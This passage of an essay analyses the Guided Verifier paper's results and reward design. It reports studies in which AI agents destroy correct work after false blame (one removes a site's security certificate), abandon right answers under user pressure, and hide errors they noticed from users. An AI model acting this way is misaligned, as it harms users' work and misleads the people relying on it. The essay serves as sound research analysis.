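| Untrained policy, untrained verifier | 45.69 | 63.46 | 69.75 | 63.00 |
| Untrained policy, trained verifier | 47.23 | 70.67 | 69.40 | 64.22 |
| Policy trained by ordinary GRPO, alone | 47.77 | 73.56 | 72.60 | 67.33 |
| Policy after guided training, untrained verifier | 49.62 | 76.44 | 75.80 | 69.56 |
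| Policy after guided training, trained verifier | 51.07 | 77.88 | 76.51 | 72.11 |

All figures are percentages of correct answers. "Untrained" means the base model without the paper's own training. MathVerse and MathVista test mathematics with images, and MMMU covers a wider range of subjects.

Adding an untrained verifier to an untrained policy had mixed effects. The MathVerse score fell by 1.14 points and the MathVista geometry score by 3.85, while the MathVista algebra score rose by 5.69. The paper's discussion reports that MathVista improved from 67.31% to 69.75%, but this compares the geometry score without the verifier to the algebra score with it. *MathVista* (2023) classifies geometry problem solving as a type of task and algebraic reasoning as a type of skill, so the two scores come from different selections of problems and one cannot serve as a baseline for the other.

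The same slip affects a claim about the smaller, 4-billion-parameter policy. The paper reports that adding a trained verifier gave 69.40%, ahead of 68.75% for the policy trained by ordinary GRPO, but this compares an algebra score with a geometry score. The verifier set-up scored lower in both subjects, with 67.79% against 68.75% in geometry and 69.40% against 70.11% in algebra.

The MathVerse results suggest that the losses from the untrained verifier come from something other than misread pictures. *MathVerse* (2024) presents each problem in several versions, which move information step by step from the written question into the diagram. With the untrained verifier, accuracy on the text-dominant version, which has the fullest written description, fell from 58.38% to 52.16%. It rose by 0.51 and 1.52 points on the two versions that rely heavily on the diagram but keep some text, and barely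 changed on the vision-only version. The overall score averages the five versions with a diagram, so the fall on the text-dominant version accounts for the entire net loss.

If hallucinated visual details caused most of the loss, the loss should be larger where the policy depended more on the picture. Invented rules, like the one about half-angles, fit the pattern better, as does a verifier that misreads the diagram and then contradicts a correct reading of the text. The policy also had more right answers to lose on the text-dominant version. The loss might not come from hallucination at all. Sun and colleagues observed that the untrained verifier often got into long, circular arguments with the policy and failed to end them. An attempt that never reaches a final answer counts as wrong even if every comment in it is true.

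Training the verifier removed most of the losses. With the policy still untrained, the MathVerse score rose slightly above the policy-only score, and the geometry score rose 3.36 points above it. The algebra score was slightly lower than with the untrained verifier, although the paper says every measure improved, and the score on the text-dominant version of MathVerse was still half a point below the policy-only score. Since training changed both how accurate the verifier's comments were and how readily it finished, the improvement doesn't show how much hallucination had lowered the scores.

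A weaker policy may gain more from a flawed verifier. Adding an untrained 4-billion-parameter verifier to an untrained policy of the same size raised the MathVerse score from 43.76% to 46.14%, and geometry and algebra scores by smaller amounts, though MMMU fell from 60.22% to 57.89%. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (Reux, Acher and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference without reinforcement learning. Models edited code that draws diagrams, and fallible verifiers gave feedback on the results. This feedback produced 11 to 20 more perfect edits for Qwen3-VL-30B, but only five more for the stronger Gemini-3-Flash. The stronger model benefited more from accurate verdicts, which kept the loop from stopping too early on a bad edit.

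The largest gains in the Guided Verifier paper came after guided training. The trained policy and verifier together beat the policy trained by ordinary GRPO by 3.30 points on MathVerse, 4.32 in geometry, 3.91 in algebra and 4.78 on MMMU. Any details the verifier invented during training did not prevent a substantial net improvement. The comparison favours the pair, because the verifier was still helping the policy during the test. The results tables give no score for the guided policy working alone, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain came from what the policy had learned and how much from the verifier's help.

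Replacing the verifier with a more capable one raised the MathVerse score further, to 52.34% with GPT-4o and 53.55% with Gemini-2.5-Flash. This suggests that the 8-billion-parameter verifier's errors were still lowering the mathematics score. On MMMU, however, both larger models led to lower scores than the small trained verifier did, 71.11% with GPT-4o and 65.00% with Gemini-2.5-Flash.

These totals don't show how often a verifier turned a right answer into a wrong one. The geometry percentages are consistent with a set of 208 problems, of which the untrained policy solved 140 alone and 132 with the untrained verifier. The verifier could have made eight right answers wrong and corrected none, or made 40 wrong and corrected 32. Distinguishing these cases would require results for each problem with and without the verifier, over several attempts because the policy's answers can vary by chance.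 Someone would then have to read the attempts that changed from right to wrong and find the comment, if any, after which the reasoning went wrong. Sun and colleagues report no such count, so their paper shows that a verifier's false claims can enter a policy's reasoning but doesn't measure how often they turn a right answer into a wrong one.

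## When do the corrections of a fallible verifier do more good than harm?

A verifier helps if it rescues more wrong steps than it spoils right ones. Sun and colleagues don't count either kind, but an appendix to their paper gives a formula for the balance between them. It uses three probabilities, written here as e, d and a:

- e is the policy's error rate, the chance that its next step is wrong when every earlier step is right.
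- d is the missed-error rate, the share of wrong steps that the verifier approves.
- a is the false-alarm rate, the share of right steps that the verifier rejects.

### The break-even condition

Without a verifier, a step is valid with probability 1 − e. With one, a step can end up valid in two ways. Either the policy gets it right and the verifier approves it, or the policy gets it wrong, the verifier catches the error and the policy corrects it. Adding the two gives

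P(valid step) = (1 − e)(1 − a) + e(1 − d)

The verifier helps only if this is more than 1 − e, which simplifies to

e(1 − d) > (1 − e)a

The left side is the share of all steps that the verifier rescues, and the right side is the share that it spoils.

Suppose the policy gets 10% of its steps wrong, the verifier misses 30% of those errors, and the problem takes ten steps:

| Set-up | Chance that a step is valid | Chance that all ten steps are valid |
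|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 0.900 | 0.349 |
| Verifier with no false alarms | 0.970 | 0.737 |
| Verifier with a = 0.05 | 0.925 | 0.459 |
| Verifier with a = 0.10 | 0.880 | 0.279 |

Suppose a policy writes 10-step solutions and each step independently has a 90% chance of being right. A verifier catches 70% of the errors but also flags 10% of the right steps, and the policy fixes every error caught and makes every wrongly flagged step wrong. These corrections lower the chance of a fully valid solution from 35% to 28%, because they fix 7% of all steps and ruin 9%. To break even, the verifier could wrongly flag only about 7.8% of right steps (0.07 / 0.90).

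In this model, a step ends up valid exactly when the verifier's verdict on it is right. For its corrections to help, the verifier therefore has to be right about the policy's steps more often than the policy is. With a = 0.10, the verifier's verdicts are right 88% of the time and the policy's steps are right 90% of the time, so the corrections do more harm than good.

The number of steps doesn't affect the break-even point, but it magnifies the gain or loss. Sun and colleagues point out that the benefit grows exponentially with the length of the attempt. When the corrections do more harm than good, the damage grows exponentially too. With a = 0.10, the chance of success is 80% of the unaided chance after ten steps and 51% after thirty.

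False alarms do more harm than missed errors when a system can go back and try every alternative. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) analyses an exhaustive search in which a missed error only adds work, because the solver eventually abandons the dead end, but a false alarm can cut off the path to the answer. If that path passes through m checks, each with false-alarm rate a, it survives with probability (1 − a)^m, so the tolerable false-alarm rate shrinks in proportion to 1/m. Guided Verifier follows a single line of reasoning, so missed errors do lasting damage too.

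### Why a stronger policy has more to lose

If the policy's error rate falls from 10% to 2% and the verifier still misses 30% of errors, the break-even false-alarm rate drops from 0.078 to 0.014. A verifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.05 would raise the chance of ten valid steps from 0.349 to 0.459 for the policy with a 10% error rate, but lower it from 0.817 to 0.568 for the policy with a 2% error rate. If training brought the policy's error rate below about 6.7%, this verifier would start to do more harm than good, even if its own error rates had not changed.

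The same arithmetic applies to whole answers. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, asked 29 open-weight models to reconsider their answers without any new evidence. On yes-or-no questions about short passages, Llama-3.1-70B fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers and broke only 5.4% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell by 1.1 percentage points, because it started with 2,921 right answers and only 349 wrong ones. On school arithmetic problems, Llama-3.1-8B fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers and broke 19.1% of its right ones. Its accuracy rose by 25.5 points, because only 17.4% of its original answers were right.

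According to *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026), for a verifier to break even, the share of wrong answers it fixes must be at least p/(1 − p) times the share of right answers it breaks, where p is the starting accuracy. This multiplier is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. In one experiment, Mistral and Llama 3.2 each solved 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again after reading the other's worked solutions. Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%, while Llama 3.2's fell from 83.8% to 67.4%.

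Swapping the roles changed both the helper and the starting accuracy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. However, we can use the counts to calculate the effect of starting accuracy alone. Llama 3.2 corrected 39.5% of its wrong answers but changed 27.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell by 16 points. At the same two rates, a model starting at Mistral's 34.6% accuracy would have gained 16 points.

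Repeating the correction moves both models' accuracy towards the same level. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if the fixing and breaking rates stay constant, accuracy converges to the fixing rate divided by their sum. For Llama 3.2's rates, that is about 59%, so the corrections would help a model that starts below that level and harm one that starts above it.

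Results by difficulty fit this account. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a materials science test, five models revised their own answers, making 342 worse and 233 better. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions, 1.8% on medium ones and 1.1% on hard ones. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had first mistaken something correct for an error.

On MathVerse, the smaller Guided Verifier policy's score rose while the larger one's fell. This is weaker evidence for the base-rate effect, because their starting scores were only about three points apart.

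### How half the objections can be false

Of the labelled steps in the data that Sun and colleagues used to train their verifier, 5.3% were wrong. Suppose a verifier catches 90% of wrong steps and falsely flags 5% of right ones. In 1,000 steps with that share of errors:

- 53 steps are wrong, and the verifier flags about 48 of them.
- 947 steps are right, and the verifier flags about 47 of them.

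About half of its objections are therefore false, although its verdicts are right about 95% of the time. A verifier that approved everything would be right equally often. Half is also the break-even point, because the condition above is met exactly when more than half of the objections are true.

The 5.3% figure is not an estimate of how often the policy errs during training, because Sun and colleagues had removed dialogues in which more than 15% of the steps were hallucinated and discarded steps on which GPT-4o's repeated judgements disagreed too much.

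Harder problems can give a very different result. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians labeled 1,860 steps in solutions to olympiad-level problems by three leading models of the time, and judged 42% of the steps wrong. At that error rate, only about 7% of the same verifier's objections would be false. However, the labels count every step that builds on an earlier mistake as wrong, so 42% is higher than e as defined above.

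### Are the rates constant?

The formula for a whole attempt assumes that error rates stay the same at every step. Sun and colleagues call this assumption conservative, because unaided models often make more errors as their context grows, while corrections should help keep an attempt on track. Pandit and colleagues found that errors clustered in the middle of solutions, after a few sound steps, so the rate varies within an attempt.

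Changes in the policy affect the break-even rate more. Zhou and colleagues found that a stronger model's errors are harder to catch in whole solutions. Pandit and colleagues found the same tendency for individual steps, where all three verifiers they compared caught the weakest solver's errors most easily. Suppose a policy's error rate fell from 10% to 2% while the share of errors caught fell from 68% to 17%, the gap between the weak and strong models described earlier. The break-even false-alarm rate would drop from 0.076 to 0.0035, or about one false alarm in every 290 correct steps. Because that gap is between two different models, the example illustrates the direction of the effect but not its size in training.

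False alarms are also much rarer on easy problems, which partly offsets this. Gupta and Joshi cite false-alarm rates of 49.0% for the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% for the easiest. At those rates, if a policy gets 20% of the hardest problems and 95% of the easiest right, the verifier would need to catch about 12% of its wrong answers on the hardest problems and 11% on the easiest to break even. Assuming a fixed false-alarm rate therefore exaggerates the danger to a policy that is strong because its problems are easy, but not to one that has become good at problems that are still hard for the verifier.

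### Does the policy repair every error and obey every false alarm?

The formula counts every error the verifier catches as fixed, but the policy may fail to fix it. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models act on feedback that cannot be wrong in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*. Models had to write text to exact specifications, such as a set number of words, and a program listed every remaining violation after each draft. After up to eight revisions, average success was 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 99.0% for Claude Opus 5, but 38.1% for Qwen3 8B and 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B. These figures include first drafts that needed no repair. It is therefore reasonable to assume that the best models fix every caught error on such tasks, but not that a model the size of the Guided Verifier policy does.

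Errors may also become harder to correct as a policy improves. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, compared with 22% for a stronger DeepSeek model, and proposed that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Deeper errors are harder to fix because a model that sets up a problem wrongly has to start again, rather than just redo a calculation. This hypothesis is based on a few older models, but if it holds, a stronger policy will make fewer errors and benefit less from each one the verifier catches.

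However, the formula counts every false alarm as a spoiled step, although the false alarm in the angle EOD problem did not make the answer wrong.

The formula also assumes that steps the verifier approves stay unchanged. Kumar and colleagues found otherwise when models revised 1,080 responses using complaints from a judge that could not see the instructions. The revisions met 90 requirements that the originals had missed, but broke 331 that the originals had met. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of these. It had not mentioned the other 146, which the models broke while changing something else. A calculation based on false alarms alone would have left out 44% of the damage. Guided Verifier may cause less of this kind of damage, because its policy adds a new step instead of rewriting the whole response.

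### Adding repair and obedience to the condition

The following extension is not in Sun and colleagues' paper. It adds two probabilities. Let r be the chance that the policy repairs an error the verifier has caught, and b the chance that it obeys a false alarm and spoils the step. Then

P(valid step) = (1 − e)(1 − ab) + e(1 − d)r

and the verifier helps only if

e(1 − d)r > (1 − e)ab

When r and b are both 1, the condition reduces to the original one. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) has a similar repair term, which gives each flag a probability of leading to a repair, but it treats false alarms as a reviewing burden. Here, false alarms can damage the reasoning itself.

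The table returns to the policy that gets 10% of its steps wrong and the verifier that misses 30% of them. It shows the chance that all ten steps are valid, compared with 0.349 without a verifier:

| False-alarm rate | Policy obeys every objection (r = 1, b = 1) | Policy resists half the false alarms (r = 1, b = 0.5) | Policy ignores half of all objections (r = 0.5, b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.737 | 0.737 | 0.511 |
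| 0.05 | 0.459 | 0.583 | 0.400 |
| 0.10 | 0.279 | 0.459 | 0.312 |
| 0.15 | 0.165 | 0.358 | 0.241 |

Resisting half the false alarms doubles the break-even false-alarm rate, from 0.078 to 0.156. With a = 0.10, it turns a loss of 7 percentage points into a gain of 11.

The gain depends on whether the policy can tell false alarms from true ones. A policy that ignores half of all objections at random halves both the good and the harm they do, so the break-even point stays the same. Its results move closer to what it would have achieved alone. Kumar and colleagues saw something similar when models acted only on the judge's most serious complaint. The harm shrank by about 60%, but the revisions still did more harm than good.

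### Why the headline theorem is an upper bound

The main text of the Guided Verifier paper presents a simpler result, Theorem 3.1. It assumes that false alarms are negligible, so a step fails only when the policy makes an error and the verifier misses it. The chance of a valid attempt over T steps is then

P_guided = (1 − ed)^T

compared with (1 − e)^T without the verifier. On this formula, any verifier that catches even a few errors helps. In the worked example, it gives 0.737.

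This is an upper bound because, for given values of e and d, false alarms and failed repairs can only lower the chance that a step is valid. Sun and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the theorem describes a "theoretical upper bound", which they hope to approach by training the verifier to raise few false alarms.

The theorem's bound and the full formula can give very different results. A verifier that flips a coin has d < 1, although the proof describes d < 1 as better than random guessing. This verifier misses half the errors and rejects half the right steps. For a policy with a 10% error rate, the bound would give a 60% chance of ten valid steps, while the full formula gives 0.1%.

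The bound also applies only within the model. In a real system, a good comment might prevent errors in later steps, which would lower e and could take the system above the figure calculated from the policy's unaided error rate. The hallucination rate reported during training is based on the verifier's own flags, so it cannot show how many errors the verifier missed or how many of its flags were false. Without those two rates, we can't tell whether the corrections did more good than harm, although Sun and colleagues say the fall in hallucinations confirms the theorem.

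## Does a policy abandon correct reasoning when its verifier objects?

The damage from false alarms depends on how often the policy acts on them, which is the probability b in the extended condition above. Several experiments from 2026 measured how finished models respond to false objections and bad advice, but none trained a policy. They can suggest how often a policy might act on false alarms when reinforcement learning begins, but not whether training with a fallible verifier raises or lowers that rate.

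The experiments with users and advisers are relevant to Guided Verifier partly because Sun and colleagues label the policy "assistant" and the verifier "user" in their prompts and printed exchanges. If the chat format follows those labels, the policy receives the verifier's objections as user messages, which chat models usually treat as instructions.

### Revising work on a judge's report

Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho measured what happens when a model revises its work after reading a judge's report. Their main test used IFEval, a set of prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as length, format and keywords. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B wrote 1,080 responses, Gemini 2.5 Flash reported faults in them, and Llama and Qwen each revised their own responses. A program then checked the revisions.

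The models received only an instruction to revise in one comparison, and a perfect list of the failed requirements from the checking program in another. The researchers ran similar tests on question answering (HaluEval) and school arithmetic (GSM8K), where the perfect report indicated only that an answer was wrong.

| Feedback | IFEval requirements met | HaluEval answers correct | GSM8K solutions correct |
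|---|---|---|---|
| None (original work) | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the task material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the task material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Instruction to revise, no report | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Perfect report | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The judge without the task material could not see the instructions in IFEval or the problem in GSM8K. In HaluEval, it saw the question but not the supporting passage. Guided Verifier's verifier sees both the image and the question, so it would probably do less damage than the IFEval result suggests.

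The revising models, however, had the instructions in context throughout. The 331 requirements they broke with the judge's report were about 24% of those they had met before revising. When they were given only an instruction to revise, they broke 56 and fixed about as many failures as they did with the report. Most of the damage on IFEval therefore came from the report's content rather than revising itself.

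Arithmetic gave the opposite result. The bare instruction to revise did the most harm, turning 69 of 265 correct solutions into wrong ones, so a model can abandon a correct answer without reading any false claim about it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can reread an instruction to check its work, but has nothing new to consult after finishing a calculation. The comparison also favours the judges, because solutions were revised only when a judge reported a fault, whereas the bare instruction applied to every solution.

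The losses on the other two tasks are less certain. In question answering, the loss was about as large under the judge without the passage as under the bare instruction. In arithmetic, the loss under the judge without the problem could have been due to chance.

Each round of feedback from the judge that saw only the response reduced the share of requirements met, though most of the drop came in the first round. On 300 of the IFEval responses, the share fell from 85.1% to 73.1% after one round, 70.6% after two and 68.3% after three. After three rounds, the share was 89.9% with bare instructions to revise and 93.1% with perfect reports.

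A judge's objections could be unreliable even when it had access to the task. When Gemini could see the arithmetic problems, only about 20% of its reports were correct, and the revisions fixed 23 solutions but broke 29. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged with the task material, its feedback raised the scores on all three tasks, by 7.1 points on IFEval, 15.7 in question answering and 5.7 in arithmetic. Without that material, Haiku's feedback lowered the IFEval and question-answering scores, and probably the arithmetic score too.

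### How many false complaints did the models obey?

Another IFEval run gives a rough upper limit for b. Gemini was given the instructions this time, but it still flagged 51.9% of the requirements that the responses met. If the models had then broken all of these, the share of requirements met would have fallen by about 44 percentage points, but it rose by 5.9 points.

The original responses failed 14.9% of the requirements. Even if the revisions fixed all of those failures, they could have broken at most 9.0% of the requirements, since 14.9 − 9.0 = 5.9. That is about a fifth of the 44% that the judge wrongly complained about, so b was at most about 0.2 in this run.

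Some of the models may have accepted a false complaint and edited the text without breaking the requirement, so this result doesn't measure how often they believed the judge. It also comes from a task where a model can reread a plain written requirement. The experiments with conflicting text and images suggest that a policy has more trouble checking a false statement about a diagram. Still, the result gives reason not to assume that every false alarm spoils a correct step.

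### Damaging finished work after a false accusation

Agents often damage correct work even when they have found the evidence that supports it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduced CAVE-BENCH, a set of 365 tasks in which an agent's work is correct but a later message blames it for a problem.

The agent can find some evidence that supports its work, such as the ticket that approved a change, but the fact that would settle the question is on a system it can't reach. The accusation doesn't specify a remedy, so the best response is to leave the work alone and ask for more evidence. After each run, a program replays events that depend on the work and counts how many now fail.

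All 14 models damaged correct work in some runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 12.5% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 19.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.2% and MiniMax-M2.7 in 60.06%. These rates also depend on the program used to run the coding agent. Grok 4.5 damaged correct work in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code and 43.1% in OpenCode.

A language model labelled whether each agent had accepted the blame and whether it had cited the supporting evidence before making any change. These labels matched experts' labels in 85.0% and 88.3% of the runs the experts checked, respectively. By this measure, Claude Opus 5 cited the evidence but still damaged the work in 11.5% of all runs, or 59% of the runs in which it did damage. Weaker models more often accepted the blame first, as Qwen-3.5-9B did in 95% of its damaging runs.

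In one task, a manager blamed a website's approved security certificate for a mismatch. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that there was no replacement and that removing the certificate would take the site off its secure connection, but removed it anyway. Three other models with the same evidence left the certificate in place and asked for the provider to check it.

The solver in the circle problem made a similar mistake when it gave up its own sound doubt to follow the verifier's half-angle rule.

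Agents got little protection from having just checked the work. In some tasks, the agent had built and verified the work itself in the same session. Across the 14 models, the share of runs in which the agent kept its work and cited the evidence was 7.05 points lower on these tasks than on tasks where it took over earlier work. Average damage, however, was about one point lower, a slight improvement. Guided Verifier's setup is closer to the tasks where the agent had just done the work itself, because its objections arrive immediately after the policy writes a step.

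### Rules and gates that reduce the damage

Mao and colleagues tested three protections on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, each in four agent programs:

- An evidence rule in the instructions required new, checkable evidence before the agent reversed verified work.
- An action gate blocked destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed the action again.
- A signal-based gate blocked them only when the recent exchange looked like a false confession or a failure to use the evidence.

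| Protection | Runs with damage | Severity of false confessions (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 37.6 |
| Evidence rule | 13.2% | 16.3 |
| Action gate | 11.9% | 21.6 |
| Signal-based gate | 10.8% | 17.1 |

The gates prevented slightly more damage, but the evidence rule did the most to stop the agents from accepting false blame. The rule would also be the easiest of the three to apply to a policy that writes mathematical reasoning, because such a policy makes no destructive tool calls to block.

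However, every accusation in the benchmark is false, so an agent that ignored all of them would have damaged nothing. The results therefore don't measure how many true corrections the protections would also block. For a policy working with a verifier, losing those corrections could cancel the benefit of the protections.

### Can models tell a false objection from a true one?

Other experiments included good corrections as well as bad ones. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) first found questions that each of seven models consistently got right or consistently got wrong. A simulated user then argued for a wrong answer to the first group and the right answer to the second.

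The two GPT-6 models gave up correct answers in at most 25% of conversations. The three Ministral models did so in 53% to 81%, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 55% to 97%, and Llama 3.3 70B in 96% to 100%, depending on the kind of pressure. When the user just asked Llama to double-check, it changed a correct answer 4% of the time, so the user's disagreement caused most of the changes.

A model that always gives way will also accept every valid correction. To separate obedience from good judgement, Basta and colleagues used a measure from signal detection theory:

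d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the rate at which the model gives way when the user is right, and F is the rate when the user is wrong. The function z converts each rate into a position on a normal curve. A model that gives way equally often in both cases, including one that always or never gives way, has a d′ of 0.

The GPT-6 models scored between 1.5 and 1.8. The Ministral and DeepSeek models scored below 0.9, although they accepted at least 79% of the valid corrections. Llama agreed so often in both cases that the researchers could not estimate its score reliably. The two groups of questions may have differed in difficulty, which would affect every model's score.

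Citing a textbook that the model could not consult made five of the seven models more likely to give way, and made four worse at distinguishing right users from wrong ones. Stronger wording made little difference, and models were usually most likely to give way at the first challenge. None of these challenges contained an argument, whereas a verifier usually gives a reason and proposes a next step. The policy can check a reason, but an invented reason may also be more persuasive than an objection without one.

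### What caution costs

Basta and colleagues also told three of the models to change an answer only if a new check or verifiable evidence supported the change. When the user claimed authority, Llama abandoned 11% of its correct answers with this instruction, down from 97% without it. But it also accepted only 38% of valid corrections, down from 99%.

The exchange can still be worthwhile. In the earlier example, with a policy that gets 10% of its steps wrong and a verifier that misses 30% of errors, the policy alone has a 35% chance of getting ten steps right. Using Llama's rates for r and b in the extended condition gives these results:

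| Verifier's false-alarm rate | Without the instruction (r = 0.99, b = 0.97) | With the instruction (r = 0.38, b = 0.11) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 42% |
| 0% | 73% | 47% |

Caution makes the harmful verifier in the first row helpful, but loses most of the benefit of the perfectly precise verifier in the second. Llama's rates come from whole answers and a simulated user, so the table is an illustration of the trade-off, not a prediction of the results of step-by-step guidance. The other two models had no comparable gain. GPT-6 Luna became more reluctant to accept either kind of correction, and Ministral 3B hardly changed.

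Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) found similar harm in *Under the Influence*. Six models had to find a safe download, choose a good deal online or select a code change while another model advised them. Deliberately bad advice lowered their success rate by an average of 40.6 percentage points, while good advice raised it by 19.9 points.

The models could still judge the advice. When asked to rate the recommended action from −1 to 1, they gave harmful actions an average of −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. Robinson and colleagues used this ability in a system that makes three separate queries. The first extracts the recommended action from the advice, the second rates that action without seeing the adviser's words, and the third chooses an action without any advice. The system follows the adviser only if its estimate of the adviser's usefulness is higher than its estimate of the model's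 own competence.

This raised success under bad advice by 36.4 points but lowered it under good advice by 17.2. A simple warning that the advice might be manipulative raised success under bad advice by 18.1 points and lowered it under good advice by 15.6. The experiment had only 24 tasks. Its bad adviser had the right answer and was trying to mislead, so it was more hostile than a verifier that makes unintentional mistakes.

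Agents sometimes identify an error in a user's suggestion without telling the user. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added plausible but wrong suggestions to tasks from six benchmarks. The largest fall in success rate was from 67.4% to 36.0%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. On customer-service tasks, three Gemini models identified the problem with the user's suggestion in 92.1% of their reasoning traces on average, but did not tell the user in 23% to 34% of those cases.

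The agents were partly protected because they could test their work. Even when Wu and colleagues told them to always follow the misleading suggestion, the agents solved 50.2% to 60.6% of one set of programming tasks, because running the tests exposed the mistake. Guided Verifier's policy has no comparable test for a geometry step.

### Would a penalty wean the policy off its verifier?

Training might reduce these tendencies. Sun and colleagues argue that their reward lets the policy rely on the verifier early on, then "mathematically guarantees a shift towards autonomy". They compare two ways of handling a difficult step. The policy can use its own reasoning and trigger no objection, or write a possibly flawed step and let the verifier correct it.

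The second choice costs one flagged step. Under the reward formula given earlier, that flag costs 0.1/T in an attempt of T steps, against 0.8 for a correct answer. If correction raises the probability of a correct answer by ΔP, relying on the verifier pays when

0.8 × ΔP > 0.1/T, or ΔP > 0.125/T

With five steps, the threshold is 0.025, so the policy benefits from relying on the verifier if doing so adds more than 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. The threshold is 6.25 points with two steps and 1.25 points with ten. The penalty is weakest on long problems, where the verifier can intervene most often.

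The claimed guarantee assumes that ΔP shrinks towards zero as the policy improves, so the policy alone must eventually perform about as well as the policy and verifier together. If the pair stays five points ahead, then for a five-step attempt the same inequality will always favour relying on the verifier.

The final results do not establish that the gap closed. If the guided policy alone were only as good as the policy trained with ordinary GRPO, the trained pair's lead of at least 3.30 points would still make reliance worthwhile in five-step attempts on all four main measures. This comparison is rough because the inequality concerns the gain from correcting one difficult step, not a benchmark average.

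### Help that carries no penalty

An unflagged step can also reflect the verifier's guidance, though the argument treats it as independent. The verifier comments on every step, but the policy loses reward only when the score is 0. In a bar-chart problem from Sun and colleagues, the policy's first message contained a plan and a question about the two relevant values. The verifier scored the message 1, so the policy lost no reward, but the verifier's comment still included an instruction to read the values from the chart and add them.

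This kind of help carries no penalty, so relying on it is worthwhile if it improves accuracy at all. The closing question that the training prompt requires even encourages this reliance. But unlike the test prompt, the training prompt does not require the policy to wait for the verifier's confirmation before giving a final answer.

Elsewhere in the same appendix, Sun and colleagues describe the policy's goal as "conditionally compliant generation", meaning it should write its next step in line with the verifier's guidance. They present compliance as useful because it lets the policy recover from mistakes. Under ordinary GRPO, an attempt that starts badly usually fails, so training makes it less likely. With guidance, the attempt can still end in a correct answer, and training then makes it more likely, including the recovery.

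But the policy learns that recovery with the verifier's comment in its prompt, so the update makes the corrected step more likely when such a comment is present. This doesn't show whether the policy could find the error without the comment.

### When GRPO makes the penalty matter

The argument from raw rewards leaves out GRPO's normalisation, which changes how strongly the penalty acts. Suppose the policy makes eight five-step attempts, all in the right format. An attempt with a correct answer earns 1 if no steps are flagged and 0.98 if one is. An attempt with an incorrect answer and no flagged steps earns 0.2.

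| Group of eight attempts | Advantage, correct with no flags | Advantage, correct with one flag | Advantage, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 correct with no flags, 2 correct with one flag, 2 incorrect | +0.60 | +0.54 | −1.73 |
| 6 correct with no flags, 2 correct with one flag | +0.58 | −1.73 | none in group |

In the first group, the update reinforces the rescued attempts almost as strongly as the independent ones. In the second group, where every answer is correct, a reward difference of only 0.02 gives the rescued attempts a large negative advantage.

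This supports part of Sun and colleagues' argument. Once the policy solves a problem reliably, GRPO strongly discourages flagged steps, even though the penalty looks small next to the reward for a correct answer. But the training favours fewer flags, which a policy could achieve by reasoning better, asking more questions or adopting methods that this verifier tends to approve.

### Does training reward resistance to false alarms?

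The answer key gives the policy an incentive to resist a harmful false alarm. Suppose the verifier objects to a correct step in a five-step attempt. Keeping the step might bring a second flag, with a penalty of 0.02, while changing it might lose the 0.8 reward for a correct answer. Keeping the step gives a higher expected reward if changing it would lower the chance of a correct answer by more than 2.5 percentage points.

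GRPO can teach the policy to keep correct reasoning after a false objection only if at least one attempt does so and reaches the right answer. If all eight attempts abandon the correct reasoning and fail with the same number of flags, their rewards are identical and every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing about the objection from that group.

The policy also needs some way to tell false objections from true ones. If it can't tell them apart, training will favour either following every objection or ignoring every objection, whichever succeeds more often. Above the break-even point, where more than half of the objections are true, following them succeeds more often. Training with a verifier good enough to help on average could therefore make such a policy follow false objections too.

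### The trained policy with other verifiers

Sun and colleagues define a test in which the policy works alone, to assess whether it has internalised the reasoning, and include a prompt for solving problems without a verifier. Their results tables omit the policy's score on this test. The headline row matches the row for the trained policy and verifier together in every column except MathVerse's text-only version, where the headline figure is 53.43% instead of 50.51%.

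Another of their experiments offers indirect evidence. They paired the final policy with verifiers that were copies of the policy saved at different points in training. The final policy was the same in every pairing, so the differences below come from the verifier, apart from chance variation.

| Policy and verifier | MathVerse overall | MathVerse text-dominant | MathVista geometry | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
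| Final policy, specially trained verifier | 51.07 | 61.68 | 77.88 | 72.11 |
| Final policy, copy from step 0 | 49.62 | 59.14 | 76.44 | 69.56 |
| Final policy, copy from step 60 | 46.93 | 51.65 | 76.92 | 66.11 |
| Final policy, copy from step 120 | 49.52 | 60.66 | 77.40 | 68.89 |
| Final policy, copy from step 180 | 48.58 | 58.38 | 76.92 | 65.67 |
| Final policy, copy from step 240 | 49.44 | 59.26 | 77.88 | 67.22 |
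| Untrained policy alone | 46.83 | 58.38 | 67.31 | 62.44 |
| Policy trained by ordinary GRPO, alone | 47.77 | 56.35 | 73.56 | 67.33 |

On MathVista geometry, changing the verifier made little difference. All six pairs scored between 76.44% and 77.88%, higher than either policy scored alone. One would expect this if the policy had learned to solve these problems and no longer needed much help.

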